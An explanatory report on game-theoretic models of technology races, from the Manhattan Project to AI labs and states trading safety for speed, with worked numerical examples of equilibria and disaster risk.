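# Racing for a decisive strategic advantage under a shared risk of disaster: stochastic-game models of technology races

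## What do these models describe, and what is a stochastic game?

Stochastic-game models of technology races describe mathematically a contest in which two rivals each want to be first to use a powerful technology, and in which a reckless attempt by either could cause a disaster that harms both. The rivals may be states competing over a weapon or firms competing over artificial intelligence. Political scientists and economists use the models to work out how much danger each side will accept to win, and which changes, such as a smaller lead or a safer technology, would raise or lower that danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose in each period whether to deploy a technology that they do not yet fully understand. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology without pause and choose when to stop for good.

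### The Manhattan Project as a case

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists met in secret at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss a nuclear bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, thought its heat might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and kill all complex life on Earth. Stafford and colleagues, who open with this episode, write that Teller's calculations later proved flawed but that the worry lasted until the bomb was tested. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. James B. Conant, one of the heads of American wartime research, watched from about ten miles away. In his *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, dated the next day, he wrote that the flash lasted so long that he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people around him had joked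 about a few minutes earlier.

The United States pressed on partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was also building a bomb. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear explains the haste of earlier years better than the decision to go ahead that July. The physics was also more reassuring than the story suggests. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists concluded that heated air always loses more energy to radiation than such reactions could supply. Still, the people involved had faced a choice between risking defeat and risking disaster. The same article reprints a remark attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending mankind. This reasoning treats disaster as worse than defeat, and Stafford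 and colleagues assume that both rivals in their model see it the same way.

The danger was also shared. A burning atmosphere would have killed Germans and Americans alike, whoever ignited it. Less extreme cases have the same structure. Criminals have stolen cyberweapons developed by the American government and used them against people around the world, and American and Soviet early-warning systems more than once falsely reported a nuclear attack. The danger was not shared in the same way during the rush from biplanes to jets in the Second World War. Accidents on American soil killed over 15,000 people in that period, as Stafford and colleagues note, but those deaths fell on the country that was rushing, and its enemies had no reason to mind. In the models, a disaster harms both rivals, whoever caused it.

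The prize of the race is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts depends on circumstances, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It is uncertain whether anyone could gain such an advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) reading group on Bostrom's chapter about the idea, one reader offered the American atomic monopoly as the standard example, and another doubted that a few bombs would have subdued the Soviet Union. The race models need something weaker than Bostrom's definition. Stafford and colleagues have in mind a lasting military or political lead, or a brief one that matters enough to set off an arms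 race. Their mathematics requires only that the lead settle the rivalry in the winner's favour.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In mathematics, a game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every possible outcome. Payoffs are numbers, and their size matters as well as their rank, because players facing uncertain outcomes weigh each payoff by its probability and add up the results. Stafford and colleagues give the winner 0, give both players −1 in a disaster, and give the loser −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and stands for enmity, or how bad it is to lose to this particular rival. A player with an enmity of 0.8 would be indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with an 80% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of victory.

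A strategy specifies what a player will do in every situation that might arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players, and all of them might do better by changing strategies together.

Many textbook games are played once, but in a race, what the rivals do this year changes what they can do next year, and luck also affects the outcome. Lloyd Shapley (1953) introduced the framework for this kind of situation in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. As Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe it, the game is in one of a finite number of states at each stage, and each player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine the payoffs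 and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each possible state next. In a technology race, the state is typically how much each rival knows. It contains everything about the past that matters for future play.

Shapley proved that when two players have exactly opposed interests, there is an equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state. Rivals in a risky race both lose from a disaster, so their interests are not exactly opposed and Shapley's result does not cover them. Fink later extended the result to any number of players with any mixture of common and conflicting interests, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

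### A two-state race with numbers

A small invented example shows how to solve such a game. Two rivals share the same knowledge, and the game has two states, one where the technology is immature and one where it is mastered. In each period, each rival either waits or implements, which means trying to build and use the technology. If both wait while the technology is immature, there is a 50% chance that it is mastered by the next period; otherwise nothing changes. An attempt with the immature technology wins with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. An attempt with the mastered technology always wins. If both rivals try at once, a coin toss decides whose attempt goes ahead. The rivals' enmity is 0.8.

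We solve the game backwards, starting with the mastered state, because the game can't return from there to the immature state. Once the technology is safe, a side that holds back only hands its rival the victory, so both implement and a coin toss decides the winner. Each side's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4. We can use that number as the value of reaching the mastered state, which leaves a single choice to analyze in the immature state.

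If both rivals wait until the technology is mastered, each gets −0.4, because mastery comes eventually and delay doesn't reduce the payoffs. If only one waits, the one that implements gets 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, and the one that waits gets 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.84. If both implement, each has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of disaster, for an expected payoff of −0.52.

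| Payoff to a rival that... | if the other waits | if the other implements |
|---|---|---|
| waits | −0.40 | −0.84 |
| implements | −0.20 | −0.52 |

Implementing is better in both columns, so both rivals implement at once. The race then ends in disaster one time in five, and each side's expected payoff is −0.52, compared with −0.40 if both had waited.

If enmity falls to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, waiting for mastery is worth −0.15 to each side when both wait, and implementing right away while the other waits is still worth −0.2. Neither side gains by breaking a mutual wait, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium, and it carries no risk of disaster. This equilibrium survives up to an enmity of 0.4, where half the cost of losing equals the 20% chance of disaster. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to implement right away, because against a rival that does so, implementing yields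 −0.32 and waiting yields −0.44. Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each side expects of the other. Stafford and colleagues also find multiple equilibria in their much richer game and concentrate on the one with the least chance of disaster, so their findings describe the best case.

### Two refinements of equilibrium, and the hazard rate

The solutions to the example are Markov-perfect equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy depends only on the current state, and no player gains by departing from its strategy in any state, including states that play may never reach. Stafford and colleagues use this concept because it makes behaviour depend on material facts, namely how good or bad each outcome is for the players and how likely it is. Grudges and reputations affect behaviour only if the modeller includes them in the state.

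In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, strategies may depend on the whole history of play, and no player can gain by deviating after any history. This rules out empty threats. Suppose a laggard (the rival with less knowledge) could cause the disaster at will and vowed to do so if the leader ever won. In a Nash equilibrium, the vow might frighten the leader into holding back, so the laggard would never have to carry it out. But the laggard would lose 1 by carrying it out and only 0.8 by accepting defeat, so the threat is empty and cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every Markov-perfect equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, but the reverse need not hold. Fudenberg and Koh place bounds on all the subgame-perfect equilibria of their race, which is a stronger result than bounding only the Markov-perfect ones because it also covers players with long memories. In the two-state example, memory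 would not help the rivals at high enmity, because a rash attempt ends the game immediately and leaves no way to punish it.

The example also divides time into periods and attaches the danger to a single attempt. Fudenberg and Koh let time run continuously and attach the danger to development itself, so they need a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year, the probability of ten years of development without a disaster is exp(−0.05 × 10), or about 61%, so the chance of disaster is about 39%. Stopping after four years would reduce it to about 18%. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the hazard falls to zero once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have already built. While development continues, the hazard rate depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls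 as that technology advances.

### What the patent-race models had and lacked

Many of these methods come from the economics of patent races, whose history Fudenberg and Koh sketch. In the early models, by Loury in 1979 and others soon after, a firm decides once how much to invest in research, and chance determines when the discovery arrives. Later models, by Fudenberg and colleagues in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987, let firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. A firm that falls behind in such a race can become discouraged and quit. For example, two firms might make breakthroughs at the same rate, with the leader needing one more to win and the laggard needing two. The laggard wins only if it makes both of the next two breakthroughs, so it has one chance in four. If the patent is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 30, the laggard quits because its expected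 prize is only 25. If the firms were tied, each would have one chance in two and an expected prize of 50, so both would stay.

Economists' models of patent races already included uncertain progress, a state that records who is ahead, and a reason for the weaker side to give up, but they did not include a disaster that harms everyone. The loser of a patent race loses money, and in much of this literature the social cost is the research spending of firms that win nothing. The models also did not let a firm that had fallen behind immediately gamble on a version of the technology that it understands badly, as a laggard can in Stafford and colleagues' game. Because of this third option, discouragement is less reliable at calming the race. Models of arms races did not supply these missing features either. Stafford and colleagues observe that most of them have no state variable, although arms accumulate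 over time.

### What a lone actor would do

Without a rival, the stochastic game becomes a one-player problem called a Markov decision process. In the two-state example, an attempt with the immature technology is worth −0.2 to the lone actor. Waiting for mastery is worth 0, the best possible payoff, because nobody else can get there first. The lone actor waits at every level of enmity, since there is no one to lose to, and the chance of disaster falls from 20% to zero.

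The same holds in Stafford and colleagues' game. Their players have a fixed chance of learning more in each period, so a lone player would eventually reach full mastery, which carries no risk, and would lose nothing by waiting. Any disaster is therefore due to having a rival, or as they put it, competition "produces risk in the first place".

This conclusion depends on delay having no penalty. If the lone actor in the example loses 0.1 for each period of delay, it loses 0.2 on average by waiting, since mastery takes two periods on average, and waiting is no better than gambling immediately. If the loss per period is any larger, the actor gambles even without a rival. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a similar incentive, because firms' profits grow with the technology and only further development can raise them. A monopolist in their model therefore accepts some danger, and continues as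 long as another year of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard rate. With a hazard of 5% a year, it continues while profits would grow by 8% and stops once they would grow by only 3%. Adding a second firm never makes development stop at a less advanced technology, and can make it go much further.

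## What does a single-decision model of the race predict?

Solving the two-state race backwards left one choice in the immature state, whether to implement now or wait. The simplest models of a risky race contain only this choice. Each rival decides once, without seeing the other's decision, and chance determines the rest, so the model is small enough to check by hand.

### Careful or reckless

The choice in the immature state can be restated for any numbers, with a careful attempt in place of waiting. A careful attempt is safe but always loses to a reckless one, which causes a disaster with probability d. As before, a coin toss decides between two attempts of the same kind, and only the winner's attempt can go wrong. The payoffs are also unchanged: 0 for winning, −e for losing, where e is enmity, and −1 for a disaster.

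Two careful rivals each get −e/2, and two reckless ones each get −d − (1 − d)e/2. If only one is reckless, it gets −d and the careful one gets −d − (1 − d)e.

Against a reckless rival, care is useless. The chance of disaster stays at d, and an even chance of winning becomes certain defeat. Mutual recklessness is therefore always an equilibrium. Against a careful rival, recklessness replaces an even chance of losing, which costs e/2, with a chance d of disaster. Mutual care is an equilibrium only if d is at least e/2. With an enmity of 0.6, the dividing line is a disaster probability of 0.3, and the payoffs on either side of it look like this:

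| Payoff to a rival that is... | d = 0.2 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| careful, against a careful rival | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| reckless, against a careful rival | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| careful, against a reckless rival | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| reckless, against a reckless rival | −0.44 | −0.58 |

When d is 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by being reckless whatever its rival does, so both end up with −0.44, though they would get −0.30 if both were careful. When d is 0.4, the game is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each alone. Each side prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and reckless if it expects recklessness. With these numbers, a side should be careful only if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to be careful. If d rises to 0.5, 43% is enough, because a side loses more by being reckless against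 a careful rival and loses less by being careful against a reckless one.

People disagree about which of the two games describes the race to build advanced AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, responds to a commentator who had argued that restraint can't hold unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the post's model, each side either builds a superintelligent AI or doesn't, and nothing changes if neither builds. Breaking a mutual pause is then worthwhile only if the gain from winning, weighted by its probability, exceeds the loss from doom, weighted by its probability. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom must be below 10%.

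How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect that line, because nobody loses while both sides keep an agreement to pause. In the careful-or-reckless game, the line rises with enmity, because two rivals who agree to be careful are still racing and one of them will lose. Fear of defeat matters in the post's game too, but only by raising the amount of trust that a pause requires.

The claim that mutual recklessness is always an equilibrium also depends on the assumption that only the winner's attempt can cause a disaster. Suppose instead that each reckless attempt carries a separate chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.6, recklessness stops being the best reply to recklessness once d exceeds about 0.43, and above that both rivals choose care without needing to trust each other. In reply to a reader, the LessWrong post's author makes the same point: if a loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing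 could be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks.

### Choosing how much safety to give up

Developers can also take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as a matter of degree. It appeared first as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then in *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs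 of the careful-or-reckless game with 1 added to each, which doesn't change any team's choices.

μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that abandons all precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, a reckless team with no skill can overtake the most skilled team possible when the skilled team takes full precautions. If μ is 4, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

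Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the capability gap between the best team and the second best. The best team wants to be as safe as it can be without being overtaken. The second team could cut its own safety to get ahead, but it would then win with a more dangerous AI. It stops cutting when winning at its own low safety level is worth no more to it than letting the safer leader win. Together, these conditions give the leader a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

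For example, let the gap be 0.3 and the enmity 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the second team 0.2, which makes their scores equal, and the model gives the leader the win. If the second team cut its safety slightly, it would win and have about a 20% chance of success, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it loses, the leader has a 50% chance of success, which would be worth 0.4 to the second team, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. The second team therefore has no reason to cut its safety, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

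The overall disaster risk is an average over all possible draws of the teams' capabilities. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so when μ is below e, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). When μ is larger, some gaps are wide enough for the leader to be completely safe, which adds a correction term and makes the risk 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so the disaster risk is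 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk. The disaster risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) above that. With an enmity of 0.6, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
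|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 7% | 31% |

The race is safer when skill matters more, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. When μ is 1 and two teams know both capabilities, reducing enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the risk of disaster from 48% to 27%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the model and found that a commitment to give away part of the winnings works like a cut in enmity. They also point out that the same payoffs fit disasters less severe than the end of humanity, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology, since every team would still be left with nothing.

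Adding teams raises the risk of disaster when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and also when no team knows any, including its own. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect can reverse, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams than with two. With an enmity of 0.6, the effect reverses at about μ = 4.5. At μ = 6, the risk is 2.4% with two teams and 1.0% with five.

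Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The least dangerous case is always the one where the teams don't know even their own capabilities. A team that knows nothing must choose one safety level for all situations, and in most of them a small cut in safety would not change who wins. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has good reason to make the cut. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the parameter values, as the table shows, and later models of hidden capability extend this comparison. Armstrong and colleagues' practical advice includes merging teams, building trust and favouring research paths where taking risks gains a team little. They concede that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build trust.

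The model's exact percentages are less trustworthy than the directions of its effects, because it assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal therefore keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain. In a real race, luck also affects who finishes first, so a tiny cut in safety improves a team's odds only slightly, and the teams would probably stop cutting sooner.

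### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race to build AGI as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, such as the United States and China. AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk.

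One country develops AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse to build weapons, or a war between great powers.

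Accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the shared cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c. If c exceeds the gain, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both countries keep to the baseline and one where both accelerate. Suppose that coming first is worth A = 10, coming second is worth B = 4, and a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x = 0.2 of coming first. The gain is then 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c = 1 and a coordination game if c = 3.

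This generalizes the e/2 condition by adding x. If A is 0, B is −e and the slower country never comes first, the gain from accelerating is e/2. If acceleration improves a country's odds only a little, a small danger is enough to make restraint stable. Two countries that overestimate how much speed helps can therefore stay in a prisoner's dilemma that their real situation doesn't impose.

The assumption about c is less convincing. Both countries incur it in full as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore adds no danger by accelerating too, so accelerating is always its best reply. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. They list other simplifications, including identical payoffs for both countries and a shared view of the risks.

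In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and it fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. They also earn interim returns from ordinary AI products. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, these returns can be enough to favour restraint, provided that the baseline yields higher interim returns than accelerating alone.

Allowing the countries to react to each other makes a bigger difference. Suppose both stay at the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. In the example with a shared cost of 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when played once, let the interim returns be zero and p be 0.9. The country that accelerates first gets its advantage of 1.8 only if AGI arrives in that same round. That has a 10% chance, so the expected advantage is 0.18, which is less than the certain cost of 1. Restraint is now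 an equilibrium, but only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated. The RAND paper therefore puts much weight on ways to verify compliance.

### How market structure moves resources from safety to speed

When firms rather than states are racing, competition policy affects how many there are. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

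Their model also predicts that once the number of firms passes a critical level, achieving AGI goes from having a positive expected value for a firm to having a negative one, and the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

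An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, doom is worth −30 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 30%. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if others will build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −9, while one that joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning expects −7.6. This could explain why executives who warn about AI go on building it, and why some of them ask for rules that would bind everyone.

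Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the increase on safety. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think it is more promising to reduce the number of competitors and give each one more support. They also find that a cautious public developer can sometimes improve the outcome.

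*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a lab goes too fast. Speed improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and the lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the model, each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

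Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk. The contest accounts for less if the other cause is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make the racing labs choose the speed he had assumed, so the contest's large share partly reflects that assumption.

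The two papers differ on what a single cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer pace, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's scenario, competitors only partly match the slowdown, and he warns that they might not slow down at all if the prize were different.

### What a single decision leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class both the Armstrong model and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which each firm decides only once. In such games, a developer can choose safety at the start by accepting slower progress. But often nobody yet knows how to make a new technology safe, and the only way to find out is to wait and learn. Firms then have to decide when to act. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may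 deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or too late because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Teams also cannot catch up in the Armstrong model. A team that starts 0.3 behind stays 0.3 behind, and can only decide how much danger to accept in trying to win. A laggard with time could also wait until it has drawn level. Stafford and colleagues find that laggards do this when the rivals are only moderately hostile or when the laggard is not very capable. RAND's repeated version doesn't include this possibility either, since neither country builds up a lead and AGI is equally likely to arrive in every round.

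Finally, each side in a single-decision model chooses without seeing the other's choice, so neither can respond to it. In the careful-or-reckless game with an enmity of 0.6 and a disaster probability of 0.4, each side needed to be at least 64% sure that the other would be careful before choosing care itself. It would not need that confidence if one side moved first, and the other could see its choice and knew it was final. The second side would answer care with care, for a payoff of −0.30 instead of −0.40, and the first side, expecting this, would choose care. With a disaster probability of 0.2, moving first would not help, because the second side would answer care with recklessness. Even then, restraint may be possible if the first side can change course later. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game can change speed at any moment, so a firm that slows down can return to full speed if its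 rival doesn't slow down too.

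## How does the stochastic game of implementation work?

In Stafford and colleagues' game, both rivals choose again in every period, so a laggard has time to catch up. Their paper is a draft from November 2022, marked as preliminary, and the proofs are in separate appendices. But the rules are simple enough that a reader can solve the main cases with a pocket calculator.

### The rules

Each rival has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of a period, both rivals observe both levels. Each then decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to implement the technology and in which version. Higher-numbered versions are more capable, and a rival cannot implement a version above its knowledge level. A rival at level 2 can therefore wait, implement version 1 (partial implementation) or implement version 2 (full implementation). A rival at level 1 can only wait or implement version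 1, which is full implementation at that level.

For example, a state might implement the technology by mass-producing a new kind of drone swarm and threatening an enemy with it. The attempt can fail because the drones don't work, the enemy has a defence, or the enemy refuses to back down.

An attempt has three possible outcomes, and two sets of probabilities govern them:

- The chance of a harmless failure depends only on the version. It is σ1 for version 1 and σ2 for version 2, and σ2 is smaller, because the more capable version is more likely to work.
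- The chance of a disaster depends only on how far the version lies below the rival's knowledge. It is δ0 for full implementation and δ1 for partial implementation, and δ1 is smaller, because the rival understands the weaker version better.

The remaining probability is the chance of success. Level 3 is an exception: a rival that reaches it has mastered the technology and can neither fail nor cause a disaster. One of the paper's charts uses σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and δ1 = 0.05, and lets δ0 vary. With δ0 set to 0.25, the chances for an attempt that goes ahead are:

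| Attempt | Success | Harmless failure | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 knowledge, version 1 (full) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Level 2 knowledge, version 1 (partial) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Level 2 knowledge, version 2 (full) | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Level 3 knowledge, version 3 (full) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The middle rows show the safety-performance trade-off. By choosing version 2, a rival at level 2 raises its chance of success from 45% to 70% and its chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 25%.

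If both rivals implement in the same period, the one using the more capable version gets what Stafford and colleagues call the "first shot". The other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If both choose the same version, a coin toss decides who goes first, even if one of them knows more. A leader that implements partially therefore gets no priority over a laggard that implements fully, since both are using version 1.

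Because a win ends the game, going first also prevents the rival from causing a disaster. A leader that expects the laggard to make a reckless attempt may therefore take a risk itself. This motive disappears in a variant of the game where a disaster harms only the side that causes it.

If the period ends with neither a win nor a disaster, each rival below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, independently of the other, and a new period begins. The payoffs for a win, a defeat and a disaster are again 0, −e and −1, where e is enmity. If the race never ends, each rival gets −q, where q is between 0 and e. That could happen only if the rivals mastered the technology and never used it. It doesn't happen in equilibrium, because using the technology would guarantee a win against a rival that holds back.

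Two restrictions on the parameters ensure that capability is worth having. The sum of σ1 and δ0 must be less than 1, so that a rival at level 1 has some chance of success. σ1 − σ2 must also exceed δ0 − δ1, so that the stronger version reduces the chance of harmless failure by more than it increases the chance of disaster. With the values in the chart, both restrictions require δ0 to be below 0.5.

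### Solving the game from the end

As in the two-state example, the solution starts with the states where the danger is over. If only one rival has reached level 3, it implements version 3, goes first and wins. If both have reached it, both implement version 3 and a coin toss decides the winner, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2.

The next state to solve is the tie at level 2. Stafford and colleagues look for symmetric, pure Markov-perfect equilibria, in which both rivals follow the same rule and neither chooses at random. That leaves three candidates in a tie: both wait, both implement partially, or both implement fully.

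Suppose both wait until one of them masters the technology. Each is equally likely to get there first, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each. Now let one rival break the mutual wait and try a partial implementation for one period. It wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ1 and gets 0. It causes a disaster with probability δ1 and gets −1. With probability σ1 the attempt fails harmlessly, and the rival is back to waiting, worth −e/2. Its expected payoff is −δ1 − σ1e/2, which is no better than waiting if

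e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

The attempt at partial implementation ends the race with probability 1 − σ1, which spares the rival an expected loss of e/2 from waiting, but it also carries a probability δ1 of losing 1. Waiting is therefore at least as good as the attempt if δ1 ≥ e(1 − σ1)/2. It must also be at least as good as full implementation, which by the same reasoning requires e(1 − σ2) ≤ 2δ0. If attempts never failed harmlessly (σ1 = 0), the condition for partial implementation would become δ1 ≥ e/2, the same threshold as in the careful-or-reckless game.

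The learning chance α appears in neither condition. It determines how long the rivals must wait, but waiting does not lower their payoffs in this game, so they have no reason to hurry even if learning is very slow.

### A tie with numbers

The parameter values above come from a chart that also sets the learning chance at 0.25 and enmity at 0.3. Stafford and colleagues plot the risk of disaster for these values but don't print the calculation, so the arithmetic here and in the next two parts is this report's own, based on their rules.

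Mutual waiting requires 0.5e ≤ 0.1, so it is possible only if enmity (e) is at most 0.2. It fails at an enmity of 0.3 because a rival expects a payoff of −0.15 from waiting and a better payoff of −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.15 = −0.125 from trying a partial implementation.

Suppose instead that both implement partially in every period. The rival with the first shot causes a disaster with probability 0.05, and half the time it fails and the other rival takes the same chance. The probability of a disaster in one period is therefore 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. By the same steps, the probability that somebody wins is 0.675, which leaves a 0.25 chance that nothing happens. Neither rival then learns anything with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and they face the same tie again. Otherwise at least one of them reaches level 3 and the danger has passed. The overall disaster risk R, which is the chance that the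 race ever ends in disaster, satisfies

R = 0.075 + 0.25 × 0.5625 × R,

so R = 0.075/0.859375, or about 8.7%. If there is no disaster, each rival is equally likely to be the winner, so each one's value is −0.0873 − 0.9127 × 0.15, or about −0.224. Both would prefer the −0.15 that they would get from mutual waiting, but neither can rely on the other to wait.

To test whether a pattern of play is an equilibrium, it is enough to check departures that last one period, because if none of these pays, no longer departure pays either. The table does this for all three patterns, with δ0 at 0.25:

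| What one rival does this period | if both otherwise wait | if both otherwise implement partially | if both otherwise implement fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits | −0.150 | −0.281 | −0.474 |
| implements partially | −0.125 | −0.224 | −0.469 |
| implements fully | −0.258 | −0.264 | −0.373 |

A pattern is an equilibrium if a rival does best by sticking to it. Waiting is not an equilibrium, but partial implementation is, because both alternatives give a rival a payoff below −0.224. Full implementation is also an equilibrium, although it gives each side a payoff of −0.373 and ends in disaster 26.3% of the time.

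### Several equilibria, and the choice of the least risky

Each rival has reason to implement fully if it expects the other to. A full attempt has only a 5% chance of failing harmlessly, so it almost always ends the race, in either success or disaster. Holding back against a rival that implements fully therefore gives up an even chance of going first and reduces the danger very little. With these parameters, full implementation by both rivals is an equilibrium in a tie for every permitted value of δ0, up to 0.5. Partial implementation by both is an equilibrium only if δ0 is at least about 0.21. Below that, each rival would want to switch to full implementation and go first.

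Stafford and colleagues report the least risky of these equilibria, so the danger they find would remain even if the rivals coordinated better, unless the incentives also changed. They concede that real rivals may fail to coordinate on this equilibrium. In their computations, the safest and riskiest equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each side then holds back only if it expects the other to.

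Because of this choice, the reported risk is a lower limit. A fall in it means that a safer outcome has become available, not that the rivals will reach it. In the example, if δ0 rises past 0.21, partial implementation becomes possible and the reported risk drops. But two rivals that already expect full implementation from each other have no reason to change, and for them the rise in δ0 only adds danger. Stafford and colleagues leave open what would happen if rivals could randomize, follow different rules from each other or respond to past conduct.

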